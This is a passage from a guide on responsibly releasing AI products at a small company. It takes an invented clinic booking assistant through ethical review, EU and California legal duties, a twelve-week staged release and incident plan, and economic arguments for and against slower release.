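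Respondents whose leaders had committed themselves to responsible AI had roughly two to four times the odds of taking each precaution. Those with a written policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of red-teaming. The paper's phrase "up to fourteen times more likely" overstates this, because odds are not probabilities. If 4% of respondents without a policy did red-teaming, the same odds ratio would imply about 38% of those with one, or nine times the share. The survey also can't show whether the policy or the testing came first, since a company that already tests its products may write a policy to match.

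The timing of an ethical review matters as much as the reviewers' authority. Reviewers at ICLR, a leading AI conference, can flag ethical concerns about a paper, but usually only after its authors have collected their data and run their experiments. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 flagged papers that authors revised after a rejection or withdrawal. Authors made no visible change in response to the concern in 217 cases and changed mainly the wording in 153. They changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76 cases (17%). Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

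That study misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and it covers papers rather than products. But a company under pressure to launch has similar reasons to revise its description of a product rather than the design. One Stanford researcher already had the data and so could not act on the panel's comments about data collection.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags to their next reviewers. A company can similarly write down its reason whenever it overrules advice and give that record to whoever reviews the next version. Having to write "we are launching because we promised a customer" may also lead a founder to reconsider the launch.

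Employees also need a way to object. In a company of ten, the founder pays their salaries, so they should be able to take complaints to the clinician or to a director who doesn't work there. None of these studies tested this, but one product manager told Smith and colleagues that when leaders take the subject seriously, other people feel free to voice their worries.

### Is ethical review slow, or just for show?

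Ethical review itself need not slow founders down, though some may object that it will. Stanford's researchers wrote roughly one page for theirs, and none of those interviewed wanted it shorter. If four people at the clinic company spend two hours on a review, their time costs $700. Acting on the result is the larger sacrifice, since it may mean giving up a feature that customers want. Founders can reasonably weigh that loss, but they will lose more if they discover the problem after building the feature.

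Critics suspect that review is mainly publicity. The 153 reworded papers lend some support to this, as does Stanford's survey, in which 73% of researchers thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely. A company can answer these critics by writing the uses it will refuse into its contract with each clinic, so that the clinic can enforce those promises.

The complaint that founders judge themselves is harder to answer. An outside panel helps, but the founder chooses and pays its members. The company could let its client clinics choose one member, and pay every member the same fee whatever they conclude. Even then, a founder who controls the company can replace the clinician and ignore the panel, leaving only customers, investors or the law to stop the launch.

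### A one-page review of the clinic assistant

Suppose the founders' first plan is an assistant that answers any medical question at any hour. Before the engineers start work, a founder describes the plan on one page. A nurse and a patient from outside the company comment on it, and the clinician decides.

| Question | First plan | Reviewers' concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the product exist? | It answers all medical questions, day and night | Patients mostly need help with bookings, and no nurse is there at night to catch a bad answer | Keep bookings and instructions for tests, and drop advice on symptoms |
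| Who does it affect without their agreement? | The page mentions only patients who log in | Patients who telephone will lose appointments to those who write | Clinics reserve a third of appointments for callers |
| What does the business model reward? | Clinics pay for each message handled without staff | The company loses money whenever the assistant alerts a nurse | Each clinic pays a flat $200 a week |
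| What will the company refuse? | The page names nothing | Insurers could use patients' messages to reject claims | The contract bans selling or sharing messages for this purpose |

The concern about insurers is realistic. Stanford's panel raised it about a proposed tool for diagnosing cancer.

Under the new design, the software sends every message about symptoms to the nurse. At night it also sends the patient the emergency number, the number for the out-of-hours line, and a notice that nobody will read the message until morning. The company's salesperson objects that rivals offer medical advice overnight. The founder records the objection and the reason for rejecting it, and the clinician agrees to reopen the question if a clinic hires a night nurse.

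If one message in 50 mentions symptoms, the change will mean that each clinic's nurse receives about 20 such messages a working day. At three minutes each, they will take an hour, and some clinics will refuse to buy the product for that reason.

Patients still depend on the software to recognise which messages concern symptoms, so the team has to rewrite its test cases around that task, including one where a patient asks to move an appointment and mentions only in passing that her chest feels tight.

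## How does a ten-person company fit these steps and its legal duties into a launch?

Dropping advice on symptoms also changes which laws apply to the clinic assistant. Legal duties depend mostly on what a product does and where its users live, and only partly on the company's size. Suppose the company has customers in the European Union and California.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring or triaging emergency patients, and AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. Anyone who sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and show before the sale that it meets the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

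| Duty | Applies from | What it means for the clinic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Help staff to understand AI | February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 | Some training, with no required standard |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | A notice at the start of each conversation |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for products already on sale | A question for the model supplier |
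| High-risk rules for listed purposes | 2 December 2027 | Relevant if the assistant sorts patients by urgency |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Relevant if the assistant is a medical device |

The duty to tell people about the AI also applies to companies outside the EU if the system's output is used there, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. BSI's *EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that a company must comply before it puts the product on the market.

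The founders' first plan, an assistant that answers any medical question, would probably have counted as a medical device. The delay to 2028 would not have helped them much, because the EU's medical device rules already apply and outside approval usually takes far longer than twelve weeks. The company has a good case that the narrower assistant falls outside the high-risk rules, because it passes every message about symptoms to a nurse without judging urgency. If the engineers later make it sort messages by urgency, the company will need new legal advice.

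If a high-risk system is already on sale when the rules begin, it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This rewards companies that launch before the rules begin, but it could also discourage them from making a large safety improvement afterwards.

### Reliefs for small firms

Small firms that sell high-risk systems may document them on a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up and outside assessors must accept. They may also scale their quality management (their written procedures for design, testing and repairs) to the size of the company. Previously, only firms with fewer than ten employees could simplify those procedures further, so the clinic company, with ten, would not have qualified. This option now covers all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies.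 A startup in which a larger company holds a quarter of the shares may therefore not qualify.

The amendments extended several reliefs to firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover, a change lobbied for by ACT, the trade association that published *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026). The clinic company won't need that extension for years. Clear standards would help it more, because a firm that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching rule. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

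Maximum fines are also lower for small firms. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter XII*, the maximum for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. With 50 clinics each paying $200 a week, the clinic company would earn $520,000 a year, so its maximum fine would be $15,600, less than half a week's spending. An order to withdraw the product would damage the company much more. Read literally, the formula gives a maximum of zero for a company that sold nothing the year before. When setting a fine, authorities also consider whether the company reported the breach itself and what it did to limit the harm.

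### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises the testing of a product before it goes on sale. Each EU country must have one for AI by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) explains that joining is voluntary. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 58*, small firms normally pay nothing, but the authority can take three months to decide on an application, which is the length of the clinic company's whole launch plan.

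At the end of a regulatory sandbox, the authority writes a report that the company can use to show it complies with the Act, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter VI*. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith also faces no administrative fines. It remains liable for any damage to other people, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

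The main benefit of a sandbox is free advice from the regulator, since protection from a $15,600 fine is worth little. The clinic company should probably launch its booking assistant without a sandbox and consider one for a later version that gives medical advice.

### Liability for injuries

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The patient can sue the company directly, and the company's contract with the clinic can't remove that right.

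The directive has no general exemption for small firms, but it lets a small maker of a software component agree with the manufacturer of the larger product that the manufacturer won't recover the cost of a claim from the component maker. That doesn't help the clinic company, which sells the finished product.

Courts have not settled how the directive applies to a chatbot's replies. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it had printed inaccurate health advice. A company might argue that a chatbot's bad reply is also only information. That argument looks weak if the assistant failed to alert a nurse or booked the wrong date, and a founder would be unwise to rely on it in other cases.

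A court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A test record that lists an unfixed failure could hurt the company in court, so founders may be tempted to write less down. But without records they would struggle to show what they had checked.

### California's chatbot law and the frontier laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are children to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law doesn't exempt small companies, but it does exclude bots used only for customer service.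 A booking assistant should therefore fall outside it, as long as the company doesn't give it a personality that encourages lonely patients to keep talking.

Another California law, AB 3030, is more relevant to clinics. If a clinic sends a patient AI-written messages about their health that no licensed professional has reviewed, it must say that AI wrote them and explain how to reach a person. Messages about appointments are exempt, but instructions for a blood test may not be. The simplest solution is to put the notice on every message.

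Laws on frontier AI (the most powerful models) mostly don't affect small developers. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. The EU's rules for the most powerful models depend on a model's capabilities and the amount of computing used to train it, so they could cover a small developer. None of these rules applies to the clinic company, because it doesn't train models.

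### What suppliers, customers and insurers require

Model suppliers set their own conditions for medical uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a qualified person to review medical guidance before it reached consumers. Suppliers revise these terms, so the founder should read the current version before the engineers start building. If a supplier finds a breach, it can cut off access, which would stop the assistant at every clinic at once.

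Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker of a high-risk product and its model supplier must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. This applies to suppliers of general-purpose models even if they publish them under an open-source licence. The clinic company can't demand such an agreement for a product that isn't high-risk, but it can still ask for notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a model.

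Clinics will send security questionnaires to find out where the company stores patients' messages, who can read them and whether the model supplier trains on them. European clinics need a data-processing contract under the GDPR, and American ones usually need a similar contract under the health privacy law HIPAA. The company then needs matching promises from its supplier. Larger clinics may also ask for a SOC 2 report, an outside audit of a company's security. The more thorough kind covers several months of operation, so a company that starts in week 1 is unlikely to have it by week 12.

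Insurance may not cover the most serious risk, which is that the assistant's answer injures a patient. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Professional liability policies for technology firms often exclude bodily injury, and general liability policies often exclude professional advice, so a company with both may still have no cover for the injury. The founder should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers it.

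### A twelve-week plan

The clinic company can fit the ethical review, the tests and the first two stages with patients into twelve weeks. The staff-days below are estimates for this invented company and exclude ordinary development work and outsiders' time.

| Week | Step | Staff-days (estimate) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethical review | 2 | Clinician |
| 1–2 | Check of laws, supplier's terms and insurance | 4 | Founder, advised by a lawyer |
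| 2 | Ranked list of failures, stop rules and release criteria | 3 | Founder and clinician |
| 3–5 | Tests alongside development | 20 | Lead engineer on repairs, clinician on patient safety |
| 6 | Trial by all ten employees, including a practice rollback | 5 | Lead engineer |
| 6 | Outside check | 3 | Clinician |
| 7–8 | 50 invited patients | 6 | Clinician |
| 9–12 | 500 patients | 12 | Founder and clinician |
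| 12 | Release decision | 1 | Founder and clinician |

The total is 56 staff-days, about 9% of the company's working time over the twelve weeks. At $700 a day, that time costs $39,200, slightly more than the company spends in a week. Outsiders' fees are extra. The clinic's nurse would also spend about eight hours in weeks 7 and 8 approving some 500 replies, at a minute each.

For the outside check, a security specialist spends two days trying to access another patient's record. A clinician who didn't help build the product writes 30 messages the team hasn't seen. Both send their results directly to the company's clinician, so the engineers can't soften them first.

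The founder and the clinician write the release criteria in week 2, before anyone has results to defend. They might require that:

- the assistant passes all 300 representative messages about symptoms to the nurse;
- no tester can open another patient's record in the final version;
- the month with 500 patients produces no known serious failure;
- reviewers catch at least four in five of the bad conversations planted in their queue;
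- staff can switch the assistant off within five minutes and restore the previous version within 15;
- the nurse spends no more than 40 minutes a day on messages about symptoms;
- the insurer has confirmed its cover in writing.

If the product misses one criterion, the company delays the release. The founder and the clinician may decide that a criterion was badly chosen, but they shouldn't change it and approve the release at the same meeting. Even if the product meets every criterion, they should open it to only 1,500 patients next, because a month of 10,000 exchanges without a failure is still compatible with up to 300 serious failures per million exchanges.

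If a serious failure halts the release in week 10 and takes a week to repair, the month with 500 patients has to start again, and the decision moves to week 15. The salesperson should therefore treat every clinic's start date as provisional.

The plan need not delay the first patients, but it will slow growth. The clinic company had intended to launch at the end of its sixteenth week of funding. If it starts this plan in week 11, the invited patients begin in week 17, on schedule. If the company then triples the number of patients every four weeks, it will have 4,500, equivalent to four and a half clinics, when the founders meet investors in week 28. Without the stages, it would have had 12 clinics by then.

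From week 35, the release stages would no longer limit sales. By then the company would have lost about $18,000 in fees, assuming that clinics pay in proportion to the patients admitted. Its weaker position with investors would hurt the company more than the lost fees. Signed contracts from the clinics still waiting would reduce that harm by showing demand without exposing patients to the product.

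### A lower-risk product

A tool that drafts office meeting notes needs much less work. If it records the wrong deadline, somebody who was at the meeting will probably notice when checking the draft. The worst likely failure is a leak, such as notes on a salary discussion reaching the whole office. Most of the effort should therefore go into controlling who can open which notes.

The company making this tool might spend half a day on the ethical review and its legal duties, and a day checking access permissions. Running 50 varied transcripts and correcting the faults could take a day and a half. Reviewing a week's use by its own staff might take half a day, and testing the off switch and deciding on the release another half-day. The total is about four staff-days, and these figures are also estimates. The product lead can make the release decision alone, and it would be reasonable to open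 the tool to all customers after that week.

A new use can change the company's legal duties or the harm its tool could cause. If a customer wants to score employees on what they contribute to meetings, the tool will probably become high-risk under the AI Act, which lists evaluating workers as a high-risk use. If a clinic uses it to write up consultations, a patient could be injured because the notes omit an allergy. The company should repeat the review before it agrees to either request, because four days of testing on office notes would provide little evidence of how the tool handles medical ones.

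### The incident plan

The company should finish its incident plan before the first patient logs in. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies how nine safety-critical industries in the United States report incidents. It counts both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. By that definition, a dangerous reply that the nurse blocks in week 8 is an incident, and the company should record it.

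Knowledge of failures is often scattered. Wei and Heim give the example of pesticides, where reports come from farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories, among others. At a clinic, the patient knows what the assistant wrote, the receptionist sees the wrong date and the nurse notices that an alert never came. Each needs an easy way to report it:

- Patients can press a button beside every reply or telephone the clinic, and neither route goes through the assistant.
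- Clinic staff have a telephone number that someone at the company answers day and night.
- Employees report to the clinician.

Wei and Heim found that AI developers' forms don't always record what harm occurred. The clinic company's form should include questions about what happened, whether anyone was hurt and whether anyone is still in danger.

People also report less if they expect punishment. In American aviation, NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for the regulator, and staff trust it partly because NASA can't penalise airlines. A ten-person company can't set up a separate body, but the founder can promise not to discipline anyone for reporting their own mistake.

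As in the staged release, any member of staff can pause the assistant at one clinic. The clinician or the engineer on call can switch it off everywhere. The timetable below separates the company's own targets from legal deadlines.

| When | Action | Where the deadline comes from |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Whoever notices the problem pauses the assistant, and messages go to reception | Company's target |
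| Within an hour | The clinician decides whether to switch it off everywhere, and an engineer saves the version and its logs | Company's target |
| The same day | Clinic staff telephone patients who may be in danger, starting at once with the most urgent | Company's target |
| Within 24 hours | The company tells every affected clinic in writing | Contract with the clinic |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a data leak | The clinic tells the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk | GDPR |
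| Within 15 days, or 10 after a death | The company reports a serious incident to the national authority | AI Act, for high-risk systems |

The deadlines in the last row come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which also sets a two-day limit for the most widespread incidents. A company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules.

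Under draft Commission guidance summarised in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, if the maker of a high-risk system doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the organisation using the system. A customer such as a clinic therefore has good reason to ask a small company who will answer its calls at weekends.

Engineers should save a copy of the system before they repair the fault. Under the rules for high-risk systems, a company must inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could hide the cause. Pausing the assistant protects patients and preserves the evidence.

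For each incident, the company records the conversation, the versions of the model and instructions, who reported the problem and when, who was affected, and what staff decided. It also records when each patient and clinic heard about it. These records contain medical details, so only the people handling the incident should have access. Before the assistant restarts, the clinician adds the failure to the permanent tests and checks older conversations for patients who encountered the same fault but never complained.

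## What are the arguments for releasing more slowly?

Under the twelve-week plan, the clinic company loses some sales and has a weaker position with investors. The four main arguments for accepting such drawbacks are mostly about what happens to people outside the company.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| External harm | A company chooses its release date by weighing its own gains and losses. Other people bear part of the harm. | It will release too early. |
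| Irreversible harm | Some releases are permanent. A company that waits can still release later. | When the risk is uncertain, it should wait. |
| Learning over time | People will know more about the risk later. What they learn could change the decision. | Waiting leads to a better decision. |
| Limited assets | A company can't pay out more than it has. Its product could cause more harm than that. | The threat of a lawsuit won't make it careful enough, so something else must hold it back. |

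### Harm to other people

If the clinic company's assistant misses an emergency, clinics may cancel their contracts and the patient may sue. But losing a few contracts harms the company far less than the mistake harms the patient.

The company doesn't collect all the benefit either, since a patient who gets an earlier appointment pays it nothing extra. Gans (2024) notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that economists usually worry that new technology spreads too slowly. If a company collected a tenth of the benefit and bore a tenth of the harm, it would make the same choice as someone who counted everybody's gains and losses. A company releases too early when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. The argument for slower release is therefore stronger for products that mostly hurt strangers, such as a voice-cloning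 tool that fraudsters use, than for products that mostly hurt paying customers, who can leave.

### Releasing now or testing first

A small example combines the arguments about irreversible harm and learning. Suppose a product brings society a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does harm of 8 per period. Society can release it to everyone now, or test it during the first period and then decide. The test involves too few people to do much good or harm. Either option reveals whether the product is harmful by the end of the first period.

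Releasing now is worth 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.2 in the first period. Testing first gives up that 0.2 and is worth 0.9 in total, whether or not a release can be reversed. If the release is reversible, society keeps the product in the second period only if it proves harmless, which adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and makes releasing now worth 1.1. If the release is permanent, the second period adds only another 0.2, and releasing now is worth 0.4.

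| | Release to everyone now | Small test first | Small test first, if it reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible release | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Permanent release | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The last column shows that the case for waiting depends heavily on whether a small test can reveal the harm. If only full use can reveal it, the test wastes a period, and releasing now is better even when the release is permanent.

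Releasing immediately isn't always best, even if the company can withdraw the product later, because withdrawal doesn't help people the product has already hurt. If the harm were 12 per period instead of 8, releasing now would be worth 0.7 and testing first would be better.

Now suppose a company makes the decision. It gets the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm, or 0.8 per period if the product is harmful. It expects to gain 0.92 per period, so releasing now is worth 1.84 to the company, while testing first is worth 0.92. The company therefore releases now, even if the release is permanent.

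The company would also keep selling the product after learning that it was harmful, because it would still gain 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 per period. Society would then get 0.4 from a reversible release instead of 1.1, because nobody would reverse it. The company would withdraw a harmful product only if it bore more than 12.5% of the harm, and would test before a permanent release only if it bore more than 69%.

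### When is a release permanent?

The argument about irreversible harm is stronger when nobody can stop the harm from continuing. An injury to a patient may be permanent, but the clinic company can withdraw its assistant before it injures anyone else. A company cannot withdraw open weights once it has released them, and it may be unable to withdraw a product that people have come to rely on. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

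A company can make its own release easier to reverse. If the clinics keep their receptionists for the first few months, instead of dismissing them once the assistant is working, they can more easily go back to answering the telephone themselves, which weakens the case for delay.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. Someone who dies because a useful medical product arrived a year late is as much a victim of the release decision as someone the product injures.

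### What does waiting teach?

A delay reveals little unless someone looks for problems during it. If the clinic company postpones its launch by four weeks and tests nothing, it learns only what other people publish. Published work can be useful. For example, every maker of a medical assistant could learn about missed emergencies from the test of ChatGPT Health in early 2026, without exposing any of its own patients. But a company can't count on a relevant study appearing in those four weeks.

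For the tests to help patients, the results must also be able to change the founders' decision about whether to launch.

An imperfect test can still justify waiting. Suppose the small test in the example catches a harmful product with probability *q*. Testing first is then worth 0.2 + 0.7*q*, which beats a permanent release now if *q* is above 29%.

### Firms that cannot pay

Even if a company is legally liable for all the harm it causes, a court can collect only what the company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm but can lose only $30,000. Shavell concludes that people and firms in this position engage in too many risky activities and take too little care.

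The problem is less severe under some legal rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. To use invented figures, suppose the clinic company has $1 million left and a 4% chance this year of causing an injury valued at $5 million. A $30,000 precaution would reduce the chance to 3%.

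| Expected cost, including the precaution | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| To the company under strict liability | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| To the company under negligence | $40,000 | $30,000 |

The precaution is worth taking for society, but under strict liability the company saves money by skipping it. Under a negligence rule the company takes it, because doing so removes its liability. A negligence rule works only if a court can decide how much care is enough, which is hard without a settled standard for testing AI products. The EU's new product liability rules are closer to strict liability.

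Insurance could close the gap, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy enough of it. If Shavell's party with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have had to bear. A government can make insurance compulsory, so that the company pays for the risk through its premiums. But if the insurer can't observe how carefully the company tests, the company may become less careful once it has cover.

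A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), he warns that compulsory insurance can also shut out firms with few assets.

Evidence from other industries supports the argument. In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers' behaviour barely changed. Part of the improvement came from small firms producing less, and those with the worst records left the market. The underlying study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), found that most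 of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied the opposite change, a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% after the decision, apparently because they spent less on pollution controls, not because they produced more.

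Both studies concern pollution, which inspectors can measure. Insurers could also judge Texan drillers by their safety records, but a new AI company has no record. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly interested in policy clauses that exclude AI. If insurers won't sell the cover, making it compulsory would effectively ban small AI companies.

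Stricter liability could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could greatly raise people's cost of insuring against injury, perhaps by more than the extra safety is worth to them.

Another weakness of the argument from limited assets is that founders can lose more than the company's cash, because their shares may be worth a great deal if the product succeeds. That gives a promising company a reason to be careful, but does little to restrain one that is about to run out of money. The argument does show that the threat of paying damages later is too weak. This supports checks before release, whether they are quick or slow, but doesn't show that delay is the right remedy.

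### The case against delay

A delay withholds the product's benefits from everyone who would have used it safely. The clinic assistant should be compared with what patients have now. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15 emergencies a month are missed because patients can't get through by telephone, and that the assistant would prevent those but cause ten of its own. Each month of delay would then lead to five more missed emergencies than releasing the assistant. Delay would still make sense if a month's work could fix most of the assistant's failures, because every later month would be safer.

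Rules meant to prevent harm can also discourage useful work. Gans cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after companies faced a possible extension of product liability. The size of the fall suggests that the prospect of liability can change what companies try to build, though fewer patents don't necessarily mean that patients were worse off.

The other main reply is that the risks become clear only when people use the product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of AI's dangers in 2025 that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn" (quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). Some faults do escape every test before launch. This is a reason to let some people use the product, but it justifies a full release only if the company would learn too little from a smaller one. Economists disagree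 about delay largely because they make different assumptions on this point.

### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy in which every industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the industries using it can't switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the more damage it does.

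Society doesn't know whether a disaster will come, but each quiet year makes one less likely. If *P* is the chance that a disaster lies ahead, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then

d*P*/d*t* = −λ*P*(1 − *P*)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability (*P*) that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a rate (λ) of 0.05 a year, which means an average wait of 20 years. On those figures, *P* falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3% after 40.

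An industry should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. Industries where the damage would be small should therefore adopt it first. In the numerical example, half the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the new one should spread to every industry over about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, this should take almost 60 years.

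Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption, because the technology would do more damage if it went wrong and because a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for decades. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

The exact number of years deserves little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old, so adopting it early brings almost no benefit. In the 40-year case, under their formula, no industry should adopt it for about the first 18 years. They also assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They call their work a first attempt. They acknowledge that early use could speed up learning and that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

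Companies that bear only part of the damage a new technology causes adopt it too soon. The wrong industries may also adopt it first, since AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough. They show that a well-chosen ban of this kind is better than no regulation.

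### If knowledge comes from use

Gans assumes that people discover the harm only by using the technology. If the technology is harmful and a share *x* of people adopt it in the first period, they discover the harm with probability *x*. A trial on 1% of users would therefore miss the harm 99 times out of 100.

With the figures from the two-period example, a reversible release to a share *x* of people is worth

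0.2 + 0.9*x*

This is highest when everyone adopts at once, at 1.1. Gans finds that a reversible technology should go either to everyone or to nobody, and that everyone should have it if the chance of harm is no more than

(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

Here *b* is the benefit, *d* the harm and δ the weight on the second period. (Gans's manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his calculation gives a plus.) For *b* = 1, *d* = 8 and δ = 1, the limit is about 22%. The first period alone brings an expected loss once the chance of harm passes 12.5%. Between those two figures, society accepts that loss because it will learn whether to continue.

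If adoption is permanent, the value in the example becomes

0.2(1 + *x*) + 0.7*x*(1 − *x*)

The last part is the benefit of learning. It is small when few people adopt, because they are unlikely to discover the harm, and small when nearly everyone adopts, because few people are left to protect. Releasing to about 64% of people is the best choice, with a value of 0.49. So even Gans's assumptions can favour holding back part of a release.

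Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which people can study a risk without releasing the product. He thinks lab learning works well for drugs and building materials but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change people's behaviour after years of wide use. His assumption fits that case better than a clinic assistant, where one nurse reading conversations can spot a missed emergency.

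### If a limited trial informs a second decision

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial can teach more than its size suggests. A developer first releases its product to *m* users, and the chance that this produces useful information is

π(*m*) = (*m*/κ)^α if *m* is less than κ, and 1 otherwise

κ is the smallest trial that is certain to be informative, and α is a number below 1. The smaller α is, the more a small trial reveals. Suppose κ is 50,000 and the clinic company tries its assistant on 500 patients. If α is 0.5, the chance of learning something useful is 10%. If α is 0.1, it is 63%. With α equal to 1, it would be only 1%, as Gans's assumption implies. The formula is an assumption about how learning works, so a company can't look up the right values for its product.

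When a full release looks too risky, Guerreiro and colleagues find that some trial is always better than none, because the first few users reveal the most. This leaves out the fixed cost of setting up a trial, which matters to a company of ten people. They also find that a developer left alone makes its trial too large, because it ignores harm to others and tends to underestimate the risk. If α is 0.5 and the developer thinks the trial's ratio of benefit to cost is twice what it really is for society, its trial is four times too large, unless the trial has already reached κ.

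Economists' usual remedy for external harm is a tax equal to that harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxing the damage after it happens would work if the developer and society agreed about the risk. But suppose that in the two-period example society thinks the chance of harm is 10%, while the developer thinks it is 1%. Even if the developer has to pay for all the harm, it expects 1.84 from a permanent release now and 0.99 from testing first. It therefore releases, because it thinks it is unlikely to owe the tax, and society expects 0.4 instead of the 0.9 it would expect from testing first.

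The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance. But the right tax would depend on each developer's optimism, which the regulator can't observe. Developers would pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimists would pay less. A single rate for all developers would be right only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose approval in two stages. The regulator first allows either a full release or a trial of limited size. After seeing the results, it approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the method still works if the developer couldn't afford to pay for the damage.

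This result depends on judging every outcome by society's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares. If the optimistic developer is right, the regulator will needlessly delay a useful product. The proposal also assumes that the developer can reverse the release. If it can't, the regulator approves or forbids the product at the start.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans studies two competing lines of research and finds that liability for harm after it occurs often works better than restrictions before release. The better approach depends partly on whether developers judge the risks accurately and can pay for the damage. A young company with confident founders and few assets may underestimate the risks and be unable to pay.

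### Which assumptions fit which product?

The choice between these economic models depends mainly on whether someone can and will withdraw the product, and on how many people must use it before the harm becomes apparent. The size of the possible harm also matters, because waiting is pointless if the harm would be small enough.

| Product | Can its maker withdraw it? | What would reveal the harm? | Sensible approach |
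|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking assistant | Yes, if reception can take over | A small trial in which staff read the conversations | A limited trial, then a second decision |
| Recipe app | Yes | Ordinary use | Wide release after brief tests |
| Powerful open-weight model | No | Attempts to misuse it before publication | Delay until those tests are complete |
| AI tutor for schools | Only with difficulty, once pupils and teachers rely on it | Years of use by many pupils | Release to some schools, with others for comparison |

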